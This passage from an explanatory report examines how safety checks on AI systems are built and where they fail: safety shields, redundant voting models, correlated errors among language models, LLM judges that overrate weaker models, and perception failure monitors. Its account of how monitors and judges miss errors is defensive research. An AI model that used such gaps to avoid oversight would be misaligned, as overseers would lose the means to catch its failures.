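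People may reject a safeguard that intervenes too often. Hobbs and colleagues describe a system on F-16 fighter aircraft that pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. In May 2016 it saved a student pilot who had passed out during a tight turn that became a dive. Its designers ranked preventing collisions below doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. During development, one pilot said that a single unnecessary intervention would probably lead pilots to switch it off. The designers therefore made it wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained to avoid the ground, a limit they based on tests of when pilots themselves felt that a recovery was due.

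### What the guarantee assumes

The proofs above assume that the model of the physics is correct, the checker receives reliable sensor data, the system can reach a safe state, and engineers can express the harm as a rule.

The slippery road violates the assumption about physics. Engineers can make the model more cautious by allowing for a range of behaviour, such as any braking rate from 3 to 6 m/s², but this makes R smaller and interventions more frequent. They can also leave the braking rate as a symbol, *a*, in the proof. The stopping distance at 20 m/s is then 10 + 200/*a* metres, and the car can use its current estimate of *a*. If the estimate is 4.5 m/s², the car needs 54.4 m to stop. The guarantee holds only if the road allows at least that much braking. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) and *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) are part of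 ongoing research on shields that can cope with change and uncertainty.

Faulty sensors can make a switch to the backup fail even if the physics is right. Suppose the car's radar overstates the gap by 5 m on a dry road. The backup then takes over 5 m too late, and the car hits the obstacle at nearly 8 m/s. Errors in the other direction cause unnecessary braking. Rueß and Burton mention manhole covers that produce false radar reflections. If a checker relies on the same camera as the planner, it offers little protection when the camera software doesn't recognise an overturned lorry, because the lorry will be missing from both components' data.

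A failed navigation sensor could make the F-16 system roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground, so the system doesn't intervene when it detects a failure in a component it relies on. This prevents a harmful manoeuvre but leaves the pilot unprotected.

A safe state must also exist, and the system must be able to reach it in time. For a car, this is often being stopped at the roadside. An aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, so its backup might fly in a circle known to be clear. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, argues that no response is safe in every situation. A robot that stops abruptly can fall if it is balancing, or drop a load it is carrying, and a driverless car has further injured a pedestrian during its fallback manoeuvre.

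Phan and colleagues' simulated artificial pancreas shows a different limit. The backup can only switch off the insulin pump. It can't remove insulin the patient has already received, so it has to act before blood sugar falls too low. Switching off the pump does nothing against high blood sugar, so the guarantee covers only low blood sugar.

The final assumption is that engineers can write down the harm as a rule. This is easy for a requirement that two aircraft stay at least 30 m apart, since their positions determine whether they comply. But Rueß and Burton point out that some decisions once made by people depend on intuition or ethical judgement, which nobody can fully specify. The 2026 survey observes that a stable controller may still faithfully carry out an unsafe goal, and that dependable control can't establish whether the goal was appropriate or authorised.

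### Why many language tasks don't qualify

Language models often have no safe state to fall back on. If someone tells a chatbot that they have taken too many tablets, refusing to answer could delay treatment. A fixed message with an emergency number is better, but it may not help a person who can't make a call. An AI agent that stops halfway through a series of payments may leave some suppliers paid twice and others not at all. Engineers can sometimes create a safe state, for example by holding all payments until a person approves them, but they can't take back a message that someone has already read.

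Harm is also difficult to define precisely. A simple program can't check the rule "Never give dangerous medical advice", because the same dose may be right for an adult and dangerous for a child. A ban on certain words would block harmless answers and miss harmful ones that use different words. No equation like the one for braking predicts what a reader will do next. Developers therefore rely on guardrails that estimate whether a text is harmful. These estimates have error rates and can't prove that a text is safe.

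In *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) note that many of control theory's safety methods need explicit equations and don't carry over to AI in general. They consider limiting an AI system, or replacing it with a traditional one at a safety threshold, more widely applicable, but this restricts what the AI can do.

Some parts of language tasks do allow a guarantee. If a language model writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a small verified program can check every step, much as Sha's checker tests a sorted list. Simple software can also prevent an agent from spending more than €100 a day or from changing a database that it only needs to read. These limits hold however the model behaves, as long as it can't bypass the software, but they don't stop the agent from spending the permitted amount on the wrong thing.

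## Redundancy and voting: theory and experiments

A checker needs a rule that separates good outputs from harmful ones, and for many tasks nobody can write one. Redundancy can work without such a rule. If several components answer the same question and one answer differs from the rest, something is probably wrong, even if no engineer could have specified the right answer in advance. This protection fails when the components make the same mistake on the same input, so much of the research is about how often that happens.

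### Copies, recovery blocks and votes

Running identical copies of a model protects a car against the breakdown of one computer, but not against the model's own mistakes, which every copy shares. Copies can still mask some software faults if their circumstances differ slightly. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) cites records from Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the software only loosely in step. The second copy compensated for 82% of the failures that software caused, since many bugs appear only when a computer is in a particular state, and the two machines rarely reached that state together. In an experiment, Ammann and Knight slightly altered inputs on which a program had failed and ran it again. Depending on the fault, the second attempt failed between 0% and 99% of the time. A car's model receives slightly different inputs anyway, because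 each camera frame differs a little from the last. But if the model never learned to recognise an overturned lorry, a slightly different view may not help.

A language model can also give different answers to the same question, because it produces text partly by chance. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this by running an agent on the same task several times. If the agent succeeds in a share p of the runs, its consistency is (2p − 1)², which is 1 when it always succeeds or always fails and 0 when it succeeds half the time. Taking the majority answer of several runs strengthens whichever answer the model already gives most often. If a system uses three runs and all failed runs give the same wrong answer, a task with a 70% success rate comes out right 78% of the time, but a task with a 20% success rate comes out right only 10% of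 the time.

A recovery block uses different versions of a component, one at a time:

1. The main version produces an answer.
2. An acceptance test checks the answer.
3. If the answer fails the test, the system returns to its earlier state and gives the input to another version.
4. This continues until an answer passes or no versions remain.

Suppose the main model is wrong on 5% of inputs, and the test catches 80% of its wrong answers and never rejects a correct one. The test misses errors on 1% of inputs, and a spare model can't help with those. The other 4% go to a second model. If it is wrong on 5% of them, the total error rate is 1.2%. But if it is wrong on half of the inputs that the first model gets wrong, the total is 3%. Littlewood and colleagues describe a 1985 experiment by Anderson and others on a system that professional programmers had built to commercial standards. A recovery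 block with two versions masked about 70% of the failures that the main version would have had alone.

A voting system runs all the versions on every input. When the answers are numbers, such as steering angles, the system can take the median instead of the majority answer, so one extreme value has little effect.

When two versions disagree, there is no majority, but the disagreement can still serve as an alarm. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the Airbus A310, on which two different programs controlled the wing slats and flaps. If their outputs differed by more than a threshold, the system disconnected after a short delay, and the crew could land safely using backup procedures. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, signals turned red when two programs disagreed. Both designs need a safe state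 to fall back on, as a safety channel does.

### How much a majority can gain

Suppose three models each decide whether an object is an obstacle or harmless, and each is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The majority is wrong if exactly two models are wrong or if all three are. Any one of the three could be the model that is right, so the probability of a wrong majority is

3p²(1 − p) + p³.

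If p is 5%, this is 3 × 0.0025 × 0.95 + 0.000125 = 0.00725, or about 0.7%, so voting removes about six out of seven errors.

Now suppose that a fifth of each model's errors fall on inputs where all three models fail together. That is 1% of all inputs, and the vote is wrong on all of them. On the remaining inputs each model is wrong about 4% of the time, so the majority is wrong on about 0.5%. The total is about 1.5%, twice the figure for independent errors. More voters would hardly help, because the error rate can't fall below the 1% of inputs where every model fails.

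If the models choose among many labels, two wrong models may pick different ones. No label then has a majority, and the system can refer the input to a person. The performance of such a system depends on both how often its models are wrong together and how often they give the same wrong answer.

Common-cause failures also affect hardware. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration disabled all three parts of a redundant system. Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, traces such failures to conditions that all the components share. In a car, three cameras behind the same dirty windscreen may fail together.

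### Why separately built versions fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that versions don't necessarily fail independently, even if the people who built them never communicated. Some inputs are harder than others, and a hard input is likely to make several versions fail at once.

They describe the difficulty of an input x by a number θ(x), the share of all the programs that developers might have written for the task that would fail on x. Two programs picked at random from this population both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs,

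probability that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the answer under independence. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

For example, suppose 90% of a car's images are taken by day and 10% at night. Each recognition model is wrong on 2% of day images and 32% of night images, which averages 5%. On any particular image, the models err independently. Yet two models are both wrong on 1.06% of all images, over four times the 0.25% expected if their errors were independent across all images. When one model is wrong, there is a 64% chance that the image was taken at night, so the other model is more likely to be wrong too.

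The table shows how often a majority would be wrong under each assumption, if each model alone is wrong 5% of the time.

| Assumption | Three models | Five models |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Night images harder | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| A fifth of errors common to all | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| Identical copies | 5% | 5% |

In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a single version fails on average on two of every 10,000 inputs. Reducing this to less than one failure in a billion takes 17 versions, although five would be enough if versions failed independently. They also show that voting does harm on inputs on which more than half of the possible versions would fail, because adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely. They had no data on how the difficulty of inputs varies in practice, so they assumed distributions that seemed plausible to them.

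Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that developers deliberately build in different ways. Each development method then has its own pattern of difficulty, and the variance in the formula becomes a covariance, which can be negative. Suppose the car also has a heat-sensitive camera whose model is wrong 5.5% of the time by day but only 0.5% at night, again about 5% on average. This model and the ordinary camera's model are both wrong on only 0.115% of images, compared with about 0.25% if their errors were independent.

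Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation for a real system. They report that the correlation was negative in data from one rather contrived experiment with artificially inserted errors, but positive in Knight and Leveson's data. A second method may also produce worse versions on average, which can cancel the benefit of using a different method. And a majority vote among three versions can be less reliable when they come from three different methods than when they all come from one, even if the methods are equally good on average.

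### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs and students at the University of California, Irvine wrote 18, all from the same specification. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with each other. To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. Each program got a different set, so that the tests wouldn't remove the same faults from every program.

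The researchers then ran all 27 programs on one million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already undergone several million tests. Six of the 27 never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of cases. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, including two cases on which eight programs failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, about 126 cases with two or more failures would be expected.

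About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group also made several mistakes that others had made. These mistakes happened because some parts of the problem were easy to get wrong, as the theory of Eckhardt and Lee assumes, and not because of the specification.

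Voting still cut the average failure rate by a factor of about 17, from 0.0007 for a single program to 0.00004 for a group of three. If the programs had failed independently, the rate for three would have been roughly 0.000001. Littlewood and colleagues note that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

Avižienis, an early advocate of separately written versions and the first author of the dependability taxonomy, strongly criticized the experiment, as did several of his former students. They argued that the student programmers in the experiment had worked casually, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the problem was too small to allow much diversity. Avižienis conjectured that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults.

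In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs were more reliable than those in their critics' published experiments. The average failure rate in one of those experiments was 0.27, though Knight and Leveson admit that the 100 test cases may have been chosen for difficulty. A later study at Avižienis's university used a 64-page specification that prescribed many of the algorithms, which left programmers less freedom to differ. The study also counted identical faults instead of simultaneous failures. The difference matters because a voter receives only the outputs, and in Knight and Leveson's 27 programs, faults that looked unrelated often caused failures on the same input.

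Knight and Leveson's best evidence came from a second experiment. In *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a group led by Eckhardt analysed 20 programs from four universities, using 921,000 test cases. According to Knight and Leveson, this group also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently, and one of its members was a critic of their work. The average failure rate was 0.006 for a single program and 0.0002 for a set of three.

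Some of the criticism remains fair. Students wrote the programs in both experiments, and the 1986 programs had at most about a thousand lines. Knight and Leveson say that their result may not extend to other applications, and they concluded only that engineers can't calculate the reliability of a voting system by assuming independence. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for the most demanding uses, such as flight control, no feasible experiment could show that versions fail independently.

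### Learned models with the same misconceptions

Myllyaho and colleagues cite a review by Gong and others that lists three ways developers can try to create diversity among learned models: training each model on a different part of the data, rewarding the models during training for differing from each other, and training many models and keeping the best. They note that the review is about accuracy, not fault tolerance.

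There is much more data on language models, because public leaderboards record how hundreds of them answered the same questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed two such collections of multiple-choice answers. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
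|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models agreed more often if they came from the same company, had the same basic architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Kim and colleagues report that Goel and others (2025) found the same pattern with a measure that also accounts for the probability each model assigns to each answer. Choosing the most accurate models for a panel therefore tends to make their remaining errors overlap more.

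Some of the overlap has no public explanation. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no announced connection between them.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examines 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 tested models answered incorrectly. Each of these questions had nine wrong options. If the models had picked among them at random, about 23% of the models would have chosen the most popular wrong answer. The actual share ranged from about 23% to 100%, depending on the question. Some of the 160 questions may have a mistake in the answer key, in which case the models were right to agree. That possibility affects all research of this kind, and such mistakes would make the models' errors look more alike than they are.

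These studies measure agreement, which affects voting but doesn't show how well a vote performs. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested a vote directly. A majority vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. When models were wrong about a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

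The comparison is somewhat unfavorable to voting, because weaker models could outvote the best one, and developers can identify the best model only if they have correct answers to test with. Still, 15 reasonably accurate models with independent errors would have done far better than 84.3%. The paper also reports that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions and concludes that the group collectively "knows" the answer. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right almost 99% of the time.

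### What diversity costs

The measures that reduced shared errors among language models had limited effects. When two models on the Hugging Face leaderboard were both wrong, they agreed about seven percentage points more often if they came from the same company, other things being equal. Sharing an architecture added about eight points. Avoiding both would lower the agreement but leave it well above chance. Using different kinds of information may help more, as the heat-sensitive camera did in the example. But Littlewood and colleagues warn that using different sensors mainly keeps the sensors from failing together, and the software that interprets their signals can still contain related mistakes.

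Each extra version costs money to write or train, test and maintain, and if all the versions vote on every input, there is also the cost of running them all. Some costs rise more slowly than the number of versions, since one set of requirements can serve them all. Boeing decided against diverse software versions for its 777 because keeping the development teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which helps to catch errors in the requirements. Airbus did use diverse software on its A320 family.

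Language models have made extra versions of a program much cheaper to write, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with generating many versions from one specification. Knight and Leveson's students at least learned to program in different places, whereas one model, or several similar ones, could well repeat the same misunderstandings across versions.

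### Using one model to check another

Shared errors are also a problem when one model judges another's answers, since a judge with the same misconception will accept the wrong answer. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. A better judge would get only 100 of the 1,000 wrong, but 80 of those are among the 200 the model missed. If the two give the same wrong answer on 60% of those 80 questions, the judge approves 48 wrong answers, a missed-failure rate of 24%. If they agreed only a third of the time, as chance would suggest, the rate would be about 13%. The judge also rejects the model's correct answers to the other 20 questions it gets wrong. It therefore estimates the model's accuracy at 82.8% instead of the true 80%.

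Kim and colleagues found this pattern in the leaderboard data. Judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company or family, and underestimated the accuracy of stronger ones. A company that uses its newest model to check an older one it still runs is therefore likely to overestimate the older model's accuracy.

Engineers relied on agreement in a similar way before language models existed. Knight and Leveson describe a common proposal to test safety-critical software by running two versions on many cases and counting the output as correct whenever the versions agree. Such a test can't detect a mistake that both versions make. Researchers in two earlier experiments assessed programs this way, so they could not have noticed common errors.

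Kim and colleagues recommend measuring each judge's error rates separately for each model it checks, using questions with known answers. A judge that works well on one company's model may miss far more errors from another company's model. The questions should include some that the judge itself is likely to get wrong, because easy questions alone would make its missed-failure rate look lower than it is.

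## Experiments on failure monitors

A failure monitor often watches only one model, so it has to rely on a signal that changes when the model fails, rather than comparing several answers as a voting system does. Researchers have tested many such signals on stored images and in simulators. A monitor's measured performance in these experiments depends greatly on what the researchers count as a failure.

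### Four kinds of signal

Monitors fall into four families according to the signal they read:

- The input: the monitor measures how far a new image or text is from the training data.
- The model's internals: it looks for unusual patterns of activity inside the network.
- The model's uncertainty: it uses the confidence the model reports, or runs the model several times and measures how much the answers vary.
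- An agent's actions: it follows the steps that an AI agent takes and looks for forbidden or unusual ones.

Different causes of failure may call for different monitors. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes several. A dog may cross the road in front of a model that has no category for dogs. Fog or a faulty sensor may spoil the image. A familiar object may appear in an unusual position, as when a lorry has overturned, or someone may alter the scene to fool the model. The model may also get an ordinary image wrong. A backup camera can help if the first camera is faulty, but not with the overturned lorry, because both cameras would show it on its side. The survey therefore recommends testing a monitor against every threat a safety analysis has identified.

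### Reading the input: SelfOracle

SelfOracle is a monitor for self-driving cars that raises an alarm when the road no longer looks like the roads in its training images. Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, built it in these steps:

1. Record camera images while the car drives under normal conditions.
2. Train an autoencoder on them. This is a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild the original from the compressed version.
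3. Calculate the reconstruction error of each image, which is the average squared difference between the original pixels and the rebuilt ones.
4. Fit a statistical curve to these errors, and choose a threshold that normal driving should exceed only rarely, such as once in 1,000 images.
5. On the road, follow the error over time and raise an alarm when it passes the threshold.

An autoencoder trained only on images of sunny roads will reconstruct images of snowy roads badly. SelfOracle doesn't use the driving model's internal state, so engineers can add it to any car with a camera. But this also means it can't directly measure whether the driving model can handle snow.

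Researchers tested SelfOracle, which checks whether inputs resemble the training data, in a driving simulator with models that had learned to steer from human drivers. They added rain, snow and darkness, which were absent from the training data. In 72 simulations, SelfOracle predicted 77% of the collisions and departures from the road, up to six seconds in advance, with a false alarm rate of 1% in normal conditions. DeepRoad, an earlier method that makes the same kind of check, scored about half as well on a measure that combines missed failures and false alarms.

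The test suited SelfOracle because the researchers provoked the failures with weather that was missing from the training data, so the results are less informative about mistakes a car makes on a sunny road. The 1% false alarm rate also excludes alarms in bad weather that the car could have handled. One demonstration is encouraging on this point. In light rain, the car wandered from the centre of the lane and the reconstruction error rose only moderately, but in heavy rain at night, the error passed the threshold and the car left the road.

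The longest warning was six seconds, and typical warnings were shorter. The car in the earlier braking example takes nearly four seconds to stop from 20 m/s, including its reaction time, so it could stop in time with a six-second warning but not with a two-second one. Even a 1% false alarm rate may be too high, because if the monitor made one judgement a second, it would raise 36 false alarms in an hour of normal driving.

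### Reading the network's internals

A neural network consists of computing units, called nodes, which either activate or stay inactive for a given input. Certain groups of nodes tend to activate together for certain kinds of image. If nodes from different groups activate at the same time, the input may be something the network never learned. Myllyaho, Nurminen and Mikkonen (2022) tested this idea on small pictures of clothing in *Node co-activations as a means of error detection*.

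They first calculated how often each pair of nodes activated together in training:

rate(n, m) = inputs that activate both n and m / inputs that activate n.

If node n activates for 1,000 training pictures and node m activates for eight of those, the rate is 0.8%. When both activate for a new picture, the monitor counts a rare co-activation. The researchers tried several limits for what counts as rare, including 5%, 1% and 0.1%.

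Four networks were each trained without pictures of one category of clothing. The table shows the number of rare co-activations per picture in a network trained without pictures of ankle boots, with the limit at 5%.

| | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Ankle boots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 8,265 | 735 | 1,000 |
| Median | 9,380 | 13,811 | 85,318 |
| Mean | 39,026 | 40,490 | 115,803 |
| Highest | 739,477 | 688,498 | 494,998 |

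The counts for ankle boots clearly stood out on average, but wrong answers about familiar clothing had counts much like those of correct ones. The network correctly labelled the picture with the highest count, so no threshold could separate the groups cleanly.

The other networks gave weaker results. The difference between familiar and unfamiliar clothing was much smaller when the missing category was shirts. In the smallest network, almost no pictures produced a rare co-activation. At one setting, a monitor that raised an alarm at a single rare co-activation would have flagged 4.2% of the ankle boots, 2.6% of the wrong answers and 1.6% of the correct ones.

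Myllyaho and colleagues conclude that the method is promising for detecting drift, because a monitor can average the counts over many inputs, but less so for catching individual mistakes. They infer this from group averages and did not run a drift detector on a stream of changing pictures. The appearance of a new category is also an abrupt kind of drift, and slower changes, such as those in fashion, might raise the counts too little to notice.

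### Reading the model's uncertainty

A failure monitor needs the least extra computation when it uses the model's own output. A network that sorts images into categories usually gives each category a score between 0 and 1, and the scores add up to 1. If it gives 0.55 to "lorry", 0.40 to "bridge" and 0.05 to "sky", the monitor can use the highest score, 0.55, or the gap between the top two, 0.15. Both values are low, which suggests that the prediction is uncertain. However, such scores can greatly overstate how likely the model is to be right.

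A monitor can also sample the uncertainty. One method, Monte Carlo dropout, works as follows:

1. Run the same image through the network many times, switching off a different random selection of nodes each time.
2. Take the category with the most support as the answer.
3. Count the runs that favoured another category. If 70 of 100 runs say "lorry" and 30 say "bridge", the disagreement is 30%.
4. Reject the answer if the disagreement is above a threshold.

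An ensemble replaces the random runs with several separately trained models. *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring* (Weiss and Tonella, 2021) examines these methods as supervisors in four case studies. A supervisor is their term for a monitor that rejects doubtful answers and starts a safe fallback, such as stopping at the roadside. Weiss and Tonella also released software that lets developers add the methods to ordinary networks. They summarise the trade-offs as follows.

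| Method | Training effort | Effort per input | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category scores | Minimal | Minimal | Misleading, and unusable for numerical outputs |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Minimal | High | Needs many runs for each input |
| Ensemble | High | High | Takes much computing and storage |

A steering model outputs an angle rather than category scores, but a monitor can still measure how much the angle varies between runs. Earlier studies that Weiss and Tonella cite found that ensembles measure uncertainty better than dropout does. But more computation doesn't always help. In Geifman and El-Yaniv's ImageNet test, the network's highest score ranked its answers much better than a score from dropout did.

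Referring uncertain inputs to a person helps most when the uncertainty comes from gaps in the system's training. Weiss and Tonella give the example of a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 4. More training wouldn't settle which one the writer meant, and a human reviewer couldn't tell either. But a person can easily read a handwritten Roman numeral IV, while a network that has never seen Roman numerals may fail.

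### Why unfamiliar inputs may be the wrong target

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that monitors should be tested on whether they catch a model's wrong answers. Much of the research instead tests whether monitors recognise inputs that differ from the training data, which the paper treats as only a proxy for error. The ideal monitor would reject an input exactly when the model's answer is wrong. It would therefore differ for every model, since two models trained on the same pictures make different mistakes.

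Their first objection is that nobody can say exactly when an input becomes unfamiliar. When they brightened the photographs in a test set step by step, one network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then to 55.2% and 37.9%. After the first step, the network still got four out of five photographs right. The researcher chooses whether to count those photographs as unfamiliar, and a monitor's score depends on that choice.

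Even with an agreed boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, a model can be right about unfamiliar ones. A monitor that rejects every brightened photograph at the first step discards mostly correct answers. A model can also be wrong about familiar inputs, which is more dangerous because a monitor that checks only for unfamiliarity is designed to accept them.

Guérin and colleagues measured how much this matters by simulating a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which they could do because they knew which images came from the original test set and which they had added. They paired each of three collections of familiar images with nine sets of unfamiliar ones and tested two kinds of network on each pairing, giving 54 scenarios. The unfamiliar images belonged to new categories, were brighter, blurred or pixelated, or had been deliberately altered to cause errors.

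When images came from new categories, the perfect detector still typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors. This is the easiest case for the detector, since a network can't be right about a category it doesn't have. The detector missed a larger share of the errors when the images were distorted or deceptive, and it also rejected many correct answers.

The 7% depends on how many unfamiliar images the test contains. Suppose a network gets 600 of 10,000 familiar images wrong, and the test adds 10,000 images from new categories, which the network can't label correctly. A perfect detector of unfamiliar images then catches 10,000 of the 10,600 errors, or 94%. If the test adds only 100 such images, the detector catches 100 of 700, or 14%. Most inputs are probably familiar when a system is used in its intended setting, so detecting unfamiliar inputs could miss most of its mistakes.

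The researchers also tested six real monitors across the 54 scenarios, comparing how well they recognised unfamiliar images and how well they recognised errors. The two comparisons gave different results. One monitor, Outside-the-Box, records the range of internal activity for the training images and rejects anything outside it. It caught the largest share of errors but wasn't the best at recognising unfamiliar images. A developer who chose a monitor by how well it recognises unfamiliar images could therefore get one that catches fewer errors.

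In the clothing study, Myllyaho and colleagues suspected that their definition of normal activity was too broad because they had calculated it from all the training pictures, including those the network got wrong. In another experiment, Guérin and colleagues removed such pictures before setting up Outside-the-Box. The share of errors it caught rose from 75% to 77% on average, a small but statistically clear improvement. About 68% of its alarms were true with or without this change.

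Other researchers still defend the older target. *Monitizer* (2024), which presents a tool for comparing monitors, holds that a network's answer to an unfamiliar input is unreliable however confident the network is. This view has some merit for safety-critical systems. If a car has never been tested in snow, a few correct answers in snow are weak evidence that it will keep getting them right, so its makers may prefer to stop it anyway. Recognising unfamiliar inputs also helps developers notice drift and find new training examples, as one of the Finnish architects reported.

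The argument by Guérin and colleagues is convincing, however, when the goal is to judge whether a monitor catches mistakes. Researchers with labelled test images already know which answers are wrong, so they don't need to use unfamiliarity as a stand-in for error. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) also adopts errors as its target, because this avoids having to define what counts as unfamiliar. Guérin and colleagues still recommend including unfamiliar images in tests of error detection, because a test with only familiar images can't show how a monitor handles unfamiliar ones.

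### Safety gained, hazard left and availability lost

Counting wrong answers still treats every mistake alike. A car that misses a pedestrian on the pavement has made the same kind of error as one that misses a pedestrian in front of it, but with very different consequences. Guérin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, therefore propose three measures that depend on what happens to the whole system. They give each situation a safety score S and a score M for progress on the system's task, then take averages over the test:

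safety gain = average of (S with the monitor − S without it)

residual hazard = average of (S with a perfect model − S with the monitor)

availability cost = average of (M without the monitor − M with it).

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the system without a monitor. In the earlier example of 10,000 labelled objects, the monitor caught 80 of 100 wrong labels and flagged 495 correct ones. If every label counts equally, its safety gain is 0.008, its residual hazard is 0.002 and its availability cost is 0.0495.

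The researchers applied the measures to a simulated car with an emergency brake. A camera model had to detect a pedestrian stepping out from between parked cars. The monitor stopped the car if the image lost contrast or objects appeared implausibly from one frame to the next. The researchers ran 53 simulations with disturbances such as smoke, rain and sun flare. They scored the monitor first on detecting the model's errors and then on preventing collisions.

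| Target | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the model's errors | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Prevent collisions | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor removed three quarters of the hazard with little downside when measured by the first target, but when measured by the second, it prevented only half of the collisions and cut the car's driving time by 80%. A single false alarm stopped the car for the rest of the simulation, so even a low false alarm rate per image could end most journeys early. Only about eight of the 53 simulations (about 15%) would have ended in a collision without the monitor, so the estimate that it prevents half of collisions is rough.

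A similar gap appeared for a drone that must choose an emergency landing zone from a photograph. The monitor removed 80% of the hazard when the goal was to reject zones containing roads or buildings, but only about a third when the goal was for the drone to land somewhere safe. Rejecting a good zone can be dangerous because there may not be another, in which case the drone opens a parachute wherever it is.

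In the third experiment, the comparison between two monitors depended on what they were meant to detect. Both watched a network that labelled photographs, half of which had altered brightness. One used features from a separate autoencoder, and the other used features from the network itself. The autoencoder monitor was much better at detecting altered brightness. When the monitors were meant to detect the network's errors, it still had the higher safety gain (0.184 against 0.074), but its availability cost was about twice as high (0.304 against 0.154), so the better choice depended on the value of a correct answer.

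Converted to rates, these figures show that both monitors were weak. The autoencoder monitor rejected 57% of the wrong answers and 45% of the correct ones. The other rejected about 23% of each, which is no better than rejecting photographs at random. The researchers chose simple monitors to demonstrate the measures, so these results don't represent the best monitors available. They still show that a gain in safety means little unless the loss of availability is reported with it.

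Running the same scenario with and without a monitor, as in the car simulation, shows which accidents the monitor prevents and which of its interventions are unnecessary. The 2024 version of *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* describes several studies of this kind, including one on aircraft taxiing. Such comparisons generally need a simulator because real traffic never repeats exactly.

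### Recent tests on perception

Combining monitors from different families improves protection, but in current results the combined monitors also reject many inputs that the model handles correctly. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) tests three monitors on images for landing aircraft. One checks whether conditions are within the operational design domain, another looks for unfamiliar images, and the third tries to predict the model's errors. About 20% of the images caused errors in the model, and together the monitors rejected about half of these. Their availability cost, which measures the loss from rejecting good images, was about 0.3. If every image counts equally, they rejected about three good images for each bad one.

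The same paper shows that how well a monitor compares with others depends on the test images as well as the target. On the original images, the detector of unfamiliar inputs gave about as much safety as the other monitors while reducing availability much less. On corrupted images, it raised many more alarms. It still left little hazard, but it lost its advantage in availability. To decide whether the detector is worthwhile, a developer would need to know how often such corruption occurs in real landings.

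Other work also uses the three measures. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses them to evaluate a monitor that learns rules about when a car's perception becomes unreliable. The rules are fuzzy, which means they work with degrees instead of sharp limits. Some recent advice still relies on unfamiliarity. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues suggest that developers may be able to verify a monitor of correctness just by testing whether it flags artificially altered data as unfamiliar. A monitor could pass this test and still miss every mistake on ordinary data. Their advice to keep records after release is more useful, because developers can search the records for failures that the monitor missed.

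### Thresholds, reaction time and people

Laboratory comparisons often give monitors an advantage that they won't have in use. Most monitors produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold for an alarm. For each monitor that needed one, Guérin and colleagues chose the threshold that best balanced catching failures against avoiding false alarms, which requires knowing which test inputs are failures. This is a fair way to compare the signals themselves, but developers have to set a threshold without knowing which future inputs will be failures.

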